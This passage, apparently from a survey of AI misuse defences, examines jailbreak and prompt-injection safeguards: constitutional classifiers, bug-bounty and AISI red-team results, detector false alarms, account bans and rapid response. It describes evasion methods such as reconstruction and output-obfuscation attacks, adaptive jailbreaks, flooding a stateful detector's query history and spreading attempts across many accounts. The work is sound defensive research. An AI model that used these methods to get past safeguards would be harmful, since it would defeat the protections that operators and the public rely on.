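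The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios. Anthropic's system card of June 2026 lists this kind of browser test under robustness against adaptive attackers. The result is impressive, but if the scenarios were a random sample, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would still be consistent with it at the 95% confidence level. The result also depends on which attacks Anthropic's attacker could find.

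OpenAI's figures come from GPT-Red, a model it trained to find prompt injections. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in a real product. The indirect attacks succeeded 3.32% of the time against Terra and 2.94% of the time against Luna, two other GPT-5.6 models.

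In an outside benchmark of strong prompt injections by the security firm Gray Swan, Opus 4.5 failed 4.7% of the time after one attempt and 63% after 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In a later Gray Swan test with 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. These tests allow repeated attempts, but the number of attempts doesn't show whether the attacker learned from the failures, so they may be less demanding than a fully adaptive test.

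The gap between static and adaptive attacks also appears when the user is the attacker. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested four families of automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models checked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks and stopped nearly all of those that used a fixed method to disguise the request. Most of the successful attacks came from attackers that revised their prompts after each refusal.

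## What have the most heavily tested classifiers achieved?

The detectors that failed against adaptive attackers had to recognise any attempt to misdirect a model. Detection has done much better at a narrower task. Anthropic has built classifiers that look only for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and has offered hundreds of people money to get past them. Few have succeeded, and those who did typically needed dozens of hours.

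The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, in which one prompting strategy works on most or all forbidden requests in a domain. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*, chose this target because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps. An untrained person needs detailed, correct help with most of these steps but can't tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that extracts a single fact is of little use to them.

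### How the classifiers are built

The method starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. For chemical weapons, the forbidden categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the permitted ones include explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines. The permitted categories limit false alarms by giving the classifier examples of harmless content that resembles forbidden content.

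A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. Software creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and combining them with known jailbreak techniques. A model also writes new attacks based on descriptions of old ones, and Anthropic adds ordinary harmless text from contractors. If a new threat appears, Anthropic can change the list and generate new training data.

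The data are used to fine-tune two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and learns to block forbidden requests, as well as prompts that set up a code for the reply. Blocking the coded-reply prompts partly addresses the problem of encoded replies that Glukhov and colleagues described.

The output classifier scores the reply after every token and stops it if the score passes a threshold. The user can therefore read the reply as the model writes it. Let $s_t$ be the classifier's score after token $t$, between 0 and 1. Training compares the label of the whole reply with

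$$p_t=(1-\omega)\,s_t+\omega\max_{\tau\le t}s_\tau ,$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training. Suppose a harmless reply gets scores of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 on three tokens. At the start of training, $p_t$ equals those scores. At the end, it is 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, so the one high score counts against the classifier for the rest of the reply. This matches how the classifier works in use, where a single high score ends the reply and a later low score can't bring it back. Training doesn't begin with the maximum because only the highest-scoring token would then receive a correction, which can make learning unstable.

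### The first bug bounty

To test a prototype, Anthropic ran a bug bounty through HackerOne, a company that pays outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They received ten questions about these weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the model to answer all of them. Anthropic described the system's design to them and, for most of the programme, let them revise a submission once after learning which answers had passed. A language model graded each answer against a list of points taken from an unrestricted model's replies, and an answer passed if it earned at least half of the unrestricted model's score.

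Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417 hours. The estimate relies partly on participants' own reports, so it may be too high.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. When an answer needed only half the detail of an unrestricted model's answer, nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When it had to match the unrestricted model's full detail, no report contained answers to more than five, and no participant had answers to more than six across all their reports.

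The grading could both overstate and understate what attackers were able to extract. Participants with the best reports mostly exploited it, either by rewording questions until they sounded innocent or by drawing out replies so long that they matched many points. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were less useful than their scores suggest. But participants could earn their money with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for better answers. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until Anthropic traced it to a software fault that had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier triggered.

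Sharma and colleagues also replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system. About 16% of these attacks succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against one trained to refuse. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. On these attacks, the classifiers lowered the success rate far more than the model's own refusals did.

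However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which is too much for a commercial product. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version with a longer list of permitted content. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and cut the success rate of an automated set of chemical weapons jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. But the bounty's participants had not attacked this version, so as of January 2025 neither version had been shown both to withstand human attackers and to be practical for a company to run.

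### Judging the prompt and the reply together

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues tested systems with modest compute requirements against human attackers. They first found that attackers could exploit the separation between the old design's input and output classifiers. In a *reconstruction attack*, the user scatters pieces of a forbidden request through harmless material, so the input classifier doesn't block it, and the model puts the pieces together. In an *output obfuscation attack*, the model replies in substitute terms that look harmless to the output classifier, which doesn't have access to the prompt that defines them.

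Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single *exchange classifier*, which checks the prompt first and then keeps checking the prompt and reply together as the model writes. A reconstruction attack often becomes visible once the model starts to reassemble the request, and substitute terms are easier to interpret next to the prompt that introduced them. The change needed no special training, because an ordinary input classifier also worked well on whole exchanges. But the exchange classifier was larger than the old output classifier, so the system used 50% more compute.

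Cunningham and colleagues reduced the running cost with a *two-stage cascade*, in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier for a decision. Because an alarm from the small classifier leads only to a second check, they could set its threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks in their own test data. About 10% of traffic reached the larger classifier. The cascade, newer models and more efficient software together made the system 5.4 times cheaper to run than the exchange classifier.

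In the final system, a linear probe on the model's activations takes the place of the small classifier. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both totals, before their conversion to probabilities:

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

If the probe's total is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the combined total is 1.2, so a strong sign of harm from the probe can outweigh a weak sign of safety from the classifier.

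In new bug bounties, participants had to get answers to eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it got answers to more than five of them that were at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The table gives the compute needed to run the classifiers, relative to the old design.

| System | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Running cost | Real traffic refused |
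|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and the one high-risk vulnerability they discovered took 30 hours to find. None of them found a strategy that got the model to answer all eight questions at half the detail against the final system. Four attacks had achieved this against the old design, after what participants reported as an average of 27 hours' work, and one had achieved it against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours.

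The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. At the old design's rate, 226,000 queries would produce about four vulnerabilities on average, and would produce two or fewer by chance about a fifth of the time. The improvement is clearer for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. Even this comparison is rough, because Anthropic changed the payments and replaced half of the questions between campaigns.

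The drop in refusals is much more certain. The final system flagged 0.05% of queries to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a month of real traffic, and some of those may have been real attacks. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the improvement was modest. Averages over all traffic also hide which users are refused most often. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised refusals more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

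No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak that made the cascade give answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. However, according to a footnote in the 2026 paper, expert attackers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty in which nobody succeeds is therefore weaker evidence than the number of hours suggests, including for the final system.

### The quality of the answers attackers obtain

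An attack that gets past the classifiers can still produce a poor answer, because the model has to handle the attacker's disguise as well as the question. Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The model answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without an attack, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that combined scattered requests with disguised replies.

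Guessing among the test's four options would score 25%. The model normally scores 49 percentage points above that, but it scored only about 7 points above it under the more damaging attack and 24 under the other. A novice can't tell which of the answers are right, so this loss of accuracy adds protection in a task with many steps.

However, that protection depends on the attack. Cunningham and colleagues infer from the difference between the two results that attackers can probably find disguises that impair the model less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI companies' models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its universal jailbreaks extract information almost as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would give.

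### Tests by outsiders

By then, AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, but the effort required had changed. In two tests of safeguards against biological misuse, six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to break one system with a publicly known technique and more than 7 hours to break the other with a new one. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who works at AISI, reports that jailbreaking took about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

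More capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition, differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI concludes that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

An ordinary attacker would probably need many more hours than AISI. When AISI tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, for example, it could read the reasoning of the company's monitoring models and switch off individual layers of protection. AISI also supplements manual work with automation. In February 2026, it announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

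Anthropic has since extended the design to cyberattacks, a much harder subject. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has a probe and a classifier to detect them. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), most products pass a flagged request to an older, less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of refusing it. On a benchmark of software exploitation, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after 27 turns on average.

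Several groups tested these safeguards around the time of the release, with mixed results:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in a public bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two that worked on a single task |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run, with the option to go back after a block | 5% of short tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and its usual safeguards |
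| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt an earlier attack, about five more on Boundary Point Jailbreaking | One complex task and several simple ones, no universal jailbreak |
| AISI | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions within hours, some steps of longer attacks later |

The public bounty and Trajectory Labs mostly attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with very similar safeguards. The bounty's result is less reassuring because participants couldn't automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI's result was interim, and its testers expected that further work might let them complete whole attacks. They also warned against using the time they took to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because they had to adapt their methods to long tasks.

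People soon disputed what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker publicly claimed to have broken the model shortly after Fable 5's launch. Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on the model in response to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic suspended access for everyone until July 1.

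Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the Amazon bypass was minor, because every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code. The post explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak may get through this "safety margin" without reaching anything dangerous. The margin was larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so the classifiers blocked more innocent users. A new classifier stopped the Amazon technique over 99% of the time but also flagged more routine programming.

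Later models show the same trade-off. For Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, Anthropic chose an even wider margin because the model was better at cyberattacks, although it reports fewer unintended blocks than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical" severity, the highest of five levels on its scale, but this doesn't rule out serious jailbreaks at lower levels.

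OpenAI has combined detection with better model training. It added classifiers that read GPT-5.6's activations, then trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse more reliably. In OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the other 8.5% are representative of real attacks, the classifiers still have many requests to catch.

### From weapons to a developer's own rules

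These results show that detection can make one class of forbidden output hard to obtain, while adding refusals that most users never notice. A bank that wants its assistant to protect an access code faces a different problem and lacks several of the conditions that helped Anthropic.

Anthropic guards a few subjects that change little over the years, so it is worth generating large amounts of training data for each. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers became more robust with more data, more varied disguises and larger models. A developer who writes a new rule into a prompt usually has no data for it and must rely on a guard that receives the rule as text. In the 2025 paper, three such guards, all based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse than the trained classifiers on robustness, refusals and cost.

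The definition of success also favours the defender in Anthropic's tests. To estimate the effect on a would-be weapon maker, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step of a process, based on their most successful participant. If the steps are independent, the chance of detailed answers to all of 20 steps is

$$0.6^{20}\approx 0.00004,$$

or about 1 in 27,000. An access code has only one step, so the same attacker would get it 60% of the time. In the first bounty, more than 30 reports obtained a passing answer to the easiest of the ten questions. None of them counted as a universal jailbreak, but one such success is all that an attacker needs to steal a secret.

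Secrets are also usually shorter than laboratory procedures. The software fault in the first bounty released at most 128 tokens after an alarm, which is a small part of a procedure but enough to print a six-digit code many times. The final system's probe averages its scores over neighbouring tokens, so it might also miss a code of only two or three tokens. A disguise that makes a model much worse at science may still leave it able to spell out a password, which the attacker can test by trying it, so poorer answers would offer little protection.

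Anthropic's published description of the Fable 5 safeguards puts techniques that reveal the system prompt out of scope and says the company doesn't intend to prevent them. Its severity scale measures how much a jailbreak helps with cyberattacks and how many targets it works on, so revealing one shop's discount code would score zero.

In some respects the bank's task is easier. Much of the difficulty with chemistry and computer security comes from honest people who ask nearly the same questions as attackers. Hardly any customer needs the assistant to discuss its access code, so the bank can block anything that might be about the code, as well as running a string search for the code itself. An exchange classifier should also help catch disguised secrets.

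For affirmative rules, the most useful part of Anthropic's design may be how it handles a conversation after an alarm. If the system passes the conversation to another model, as Fable 5 does, a customer who enters the right password but triggers a false alarm may still get the answer. But the second model must then keep the rules itself, and an attacker can trigger an alarm on purpose to reach it.

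## What changes when attackers can retry and defenders can respond?

Most results so far describe a single message or exchange. A deployed assistant handles millions of exchanges, nearly all of them innocent, and an attacker who fails can try again. The company can also act between attempts by closing accounts or updating its detector.

### Why most alarms can be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common violations are. If $V$ means that an exchange breaks a rule and $F$ means that the detector flags it, Bayes' rule gives

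$$P(V\mid F)=\frac{P(F\mid V)\,P(V)}{P(F\mid V)\,P(V)+P(F\mid \neg V)\,P(\neg V)}.$$

GPT-4, as a judge of RuLES exchanges, caught 94% of violations and wrongly flagged about 30% of compliant replies. About half of those exchanges contained a violation, so most of its alarms were correct. If only 1% of exchanges contained one, the share would be

$$\frac{0.94\times0.01}{0.94\times0.01+0.30\times0.99}\approx 3\%.$$

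In 10,000 exchanges, the judge would raise 94 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones.

The best classifiers flag far fewer exchanges. Anthropic's final system for weapons questions flagged 0.05% of real traffic. At that rate, it would flag 5,000 of ten million exchanges, compared with about three million for the GPT-4 judge. But if only 100 of those ten million exchanges were attacks, at least 4,900 of the 5,000 flags would be false.

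Computer security had this problem long before chatbots. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer network that logs 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If the detector catches every intrusion and raises one false alarm per 100,000 innocent events, about two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, the share falls to 58%. If it catches every intrusion but raises one false alarm per 1,000 innocent events, the share falls to 2%. The false-positive rate therefore matters much more than the detection rate. Axelsson expected staff to soon ignore a system whose alarms were mostly false.

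### Retries and bans

Suppose each attempt to extract a secret succeeds with probability $p = 0.001$, independently of the others. An attacker who makes 1,000 attempts succeeds at least once with probability

$$1-(1-0.001)^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

Now suppose that each failed attempt leads to a ban with probability $d$. Let $S$ be the chance that an attacker with one account ever succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p$. If it fails and the account survives, the attacker is back at the start, so

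$$S=p+(1-p)(1-d)\,S \quad\Rightarrow\quad S=\frac{p}{p+d-pd}.$$

The table shows the result for $p=0.001$. The last column is $1/S$, the average number of accounts an attacker would use up before succeeding.

| Chance that a failed attempt leads to a ban | Chance that one account ever succeeds | Accounts needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 11 |
| 10% | 1.0% | 101 |
| 50% | 0.2% | about 500 |
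| 100% | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Even a detector that flags one failed attempt in a hundred helps a great deal against persistent attackers, because each retry is another chance to catch them.

However, innocent users also give the detector many chances to make a mistake. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone who sends 1,000 messages a year has a 39% chance of at least one false flag. A company that banned people at the first flag would lose many of its most active customers. If it waited for the third flag, the chance of a wrongful ban would fall to about 1.4%, while the attacker's chance of success (with $d=0.5$) would rise only from 0.2% to 0.6%. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* also warns against acting on every alarm when few users are hackers, and proposes rules for how long to wait before responding.

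The 1.4% figure holds only if false flags fall on users at random. But a chemistry teacher or a security engineer may trigger the same detector every week, so counting flags protects them much less than it protects other people.

### Attackers with many accounts

If an attacker has $m$ accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-(1-S)^m$. With $S=0.2\%$, this is 18% for 100 accounts and 86% for 1,000. Bans therefore work by making attacks more expensive, and their effect depends on the price of an account.

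Some attackers use thousands of accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic believes they used to train their own models. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. At $S=0.2\%$ per account, 20,000 accounts would produce about 40 successes on average.

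If the company can link the accounts and ban the whole network after one detection, 20,000 accounts give the attacker little more protection than one. Anthropic traced these campaigns through shared payment methods, internet addresses and synchronised timing. But the companies behind them were sending huge numbers of similar requests, and an attacker who needs only a few hundred messages would leave a much fainter pattern.

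A company can also make accounts harder to obtain. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) suggests stronger checks of identity or payment, and Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic has started asking some users for identification. A shoe shop whose assistant talks to anonymous visitors has no accounts to ban and would lose customers if it asked for identification.

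### When attempts aren't independent

The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. This can overstate or understate an attacker's strength.

If an attack fails because the model reliably refuses that kind of request, repeating it achieves nothing. An average success rate of 0.1% might mean that one method in 1,000 always works and the rest never do. Trying a randomly chosen method 1,000 times would then have a 0.1% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% if each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance.

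More often, attackers probably learn from their failures, so $p$ rises as they go. For example, the successful attacks in Nasr and colleagues' automated search usually took only a few dozen attempts. If a bank's assistant uses a publicly available model, attackers may also practise on another copy and have a high chance of success on their first attempt against the bank. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, $p$ rises for other attackers too.

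The chance of a ban also varies between attackers. An attacker whose disguise evades the detector once may evade it every time, so $d$ can be close to zero for the most dangerous users even if it averages 50%.

### Detecting a series of queries

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) tested a defence based on bans for image classifiers. The attacker sees only the label the classifier gives each image. The attacker typically submits thousands of slightly different versions of one picture to find a small change that produces a wrong label. The series is unusual even though each version may look innocent.

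Chen and colleagues' detector stores each user's recent queries. A neural network converts every image into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar lists. If a new query is too close, on average, to its 50 nearest neighbours in the user's history, the system cancels the account. The researchers set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images submitted in random order. Real customers might trigger more false alarms, for instance by uploading many frames of the same video.

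The table shows how many times the detector caught each attack before the attack produced one successful image, which is also the number of accounts the attacker would lose.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation with queries disguised by a neural network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
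| Attack developed on a local copy trained with some queries | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The detector caught the unmodified attacks about once every 51 queries, which is as fast as its design allows. The third attack disguised its queries so they no longer resembled each other, and an account then lasted about 138 queries. The last attack triggered the fewest detections, but it rarely worked and aimed only for the most likely wrong label, not one the attacker chose.

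The disguised attack would have triggered only 12 detections if the detector had compared raw pixels, so the choice of similarity measure changed the number of detections eightfold. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) later derived upper limits on how many attacks such a detector can catch at a given false-positive rate.

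Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost for an attacker who uses one account and somehow knows when the next query would trigger an alarm. If the system stores the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can replace them all with random images before each query that would trigger an alarm. At Google's prices at the time, this would raise the cost of one successful image from about $20 to $1,500.

The defence doesn't work against an attacker who prepares the image entirely on another model and submits it once. It also needs at least 50 earlier queries to raise an alarm, and a hostile user may extract a password from a chatbot with far fewer.

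### Judging a whole session

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied sessions in a setting much closer to the bank's. Gandalf is an online game by the security company Lakera in which players try to extract a password from a language model's system prompt. Players must enter the password to pass a level, so the game records whether an attack worked. The study collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players in late 2024 and randomly assigned models and types of application.

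Pfister and colleagues measure security as the share of attackers who never succeed, $Q$, and usability as the share of innocent sessions without a single block, $R$. A developer chooses a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and tries to maximise

$$(1-\lambda)\,Q+\lambda R.$$

Suppose a defence stops 90% of attackers and leaves 80% of innocent sessions undisturbed. If usability has a weight of $\lambda=0.5$, the defence scores 0.85 and a system that blocks everything scores 0.5. With $\lambda=0.1$, the defence scores 0.89 and blocking everything scores 0.90, so a developer who gives usability that little weight would get a higher score by blocking every session.

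Measuring whole sessions makes the cost to ordinary users more visible, because false alarms accumulate over a conversation.

The strongest level combined a long defensive prompt, a search for telltale strings and a second model call to check for malicious behaviour. Players at this level had already beaten each defence separately, but only 2.9% to 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the type of application. The defences tended to catch different attacks. When the researchers resubmitted the last prompts from recorded sessions, all three defences blocked the same attack in only 14.5% of cases.

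They then calculated what would have happened if the system had ended each session after three flags. With the combined defence, this would have stopped 75% of the attacks that the separate defences had all missed. No detector flagged the final message in these attacks, but the player's earlier attempts had been flagged three times, so the session would have ended before the player sent it.

The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the players didn't know about the limit and could have started new sessions. The effect on innocent users is also uncertain. Lower limits ended more innocent sessions, but the researchers built those sessions from randomly combined prompts, including some from a set of 60 they wrote to resemble attacks. A real user who triggers one false alarm may rephrase the same question and trigger another.

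The long defensive prompt made the models' answers to ordinary questions noticeably shorter, even when the models didn't refuse. A developer who counts only refusals would miss this drawback.

A limit per session also has little effect if it resets with each new session. *The Violation State (2026)* describes 30 ChatGPT sessions that repeatedly triggered copyright refusals. The researchers saw no warnings or extra scrutiny on the account, although OpenAI may run slower checks that such a small test wouldn't reveal. *Magnet (2026)* reports that users can build a harmful capability through innocent-looking tasks in separate sessions, and recommends tracking what a user has obtained over time instead of looking for bad intent in each conversation.

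### Responding to a new attack

A company can also use successful attacks to improve its detector. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how much a defender can learn from a single example of a new jailbreak.

The researchers gave a language model an example of each of six known attack strategies and had it write up to 1,000 similar attacks per strategy on other forbidden topics. They then fine-tuned a guard on these attacks and on innocent prompts, and adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate roughly the same. The success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks with the same strategy and more than 15-fold for variants the guard hadn't seen. Without the generated attacks, the average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% with all 1,000.

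Filters that searched for fixed text patterns also worked well against the original strategies but much less well against variants. The variants were chosen in advance, so nobody attacked the updated guard directly. The experiment also assumed that the company could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, when it has more time and computing power than during the conversation.

Recognising a jailbreak afterwards requires a record of the conversation. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it requires customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and it admits that this policy has a real downside. This defence, too, burdens ordinary users, who lose some privacy.

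Little public data exists on how long fixes take. In the Fable 5 case, 18 days after the government's order, Anthropic announced a classifier that blocked the reported technique, but access to the model was suspended in the meantime. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse (2025)* describes a hypothetical developer that gives itself a month to respond to a new universal jailbreak and restricts access if it can't reduce the risk.

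A fix also can't begin until the company learns of the attack. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) found that only OpenAI and Anthropic among the leading developers had concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI evidence of a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call for published figures on how long each developer takes to fix a jailbreak. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a researcher claimed in December that a jailbreak described in July still worked and that Anthropic wasn't answering reports.

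Developers do pay for some reports. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 in July 2026. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also tests whether the company's monitoring detects the attacks ($d$ in the calculation above). OpenAI's separate safety bounty excludes jailbreaks but accepts reports of ways to evade account bans.

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous half-year (January 2026 edition) and 690,000 in the first half of 2025 (2025 edition). These bans cover every kind of policy breach, including use from unsupported countries, so they don't show how many people attempted jailbreaks. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals but only 0.4%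 of all bans. The rate of wrongful bans could be higher, since many people never appeal.

### Which rules benefit

Bans and rapid fixes help most when an attacker needs many answers. Suppose an attacker has a working jailbreak, but each request has a 10% chance of triggering a ban before the answer arrives. The attacker has a 90% chance of getting one answer, but only about a 12% chance ($0.9^{20}$) of getting 20 in a row. This favours the defender when the task takes many steps, as weapons development does. But an attacker who can continue from a new account after each ban would need only about two replacement accounts on average to get all 20 answers. To prevent this, the company has to link the accounts or fix the jailbreak before the attacker finishes.

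An attacker who wants a bank's access code needs to succeed only once. Peng and colleagues warn against relying on rapid response alone when a single output can cause serious harm. Bans can protect the code while the attacker is searching for a method, as long as the failed attempts are noticeable, but they do little against an attacker who already has a working method. If the bank changes the code every hour, an attacker who wants lasting access must succeed repeatedly, which gives the detector more chances to catch the attack.

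Bans work poorly with affirmative rules. In the Authentication scenario, a wrongly banned customer can't get the secret even with the right password. Bans can also punish the wrong person in an indirect prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. Closing it would cut the victim off from the assistant, while the attacker could keep emailing other people.
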